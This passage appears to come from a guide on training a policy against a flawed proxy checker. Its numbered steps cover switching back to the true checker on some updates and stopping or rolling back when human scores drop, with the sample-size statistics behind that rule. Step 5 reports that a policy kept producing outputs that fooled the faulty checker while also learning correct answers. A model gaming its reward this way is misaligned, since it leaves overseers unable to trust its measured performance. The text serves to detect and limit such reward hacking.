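5. **Return to the unbiased signal if human scores level off while the substitute's scores rise.** Using it for some of the updates may be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty and the true checker during training. With the true checker on one update in ten, runs that would otherwise have levelled off early mostly just learned more slowly. Preventing a collapse took the true checker on every second update. In most cases the policy kept producing the outputs that fooled the faulty checker, but it learned to combine them with correct answers. Switching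 only after human scores have levelled off may work less well.

6. **Stop if human scores fall by more than chance would explain.** With 400 labels per check and about half the outputs acceptable, a difference between two checks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a small drop calls for more labels first. If the fall is real, go back to an earlier checkpoint, and measure its quality with new labels. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with 400 labels each, the apparent best would score nearly 5 points too high.
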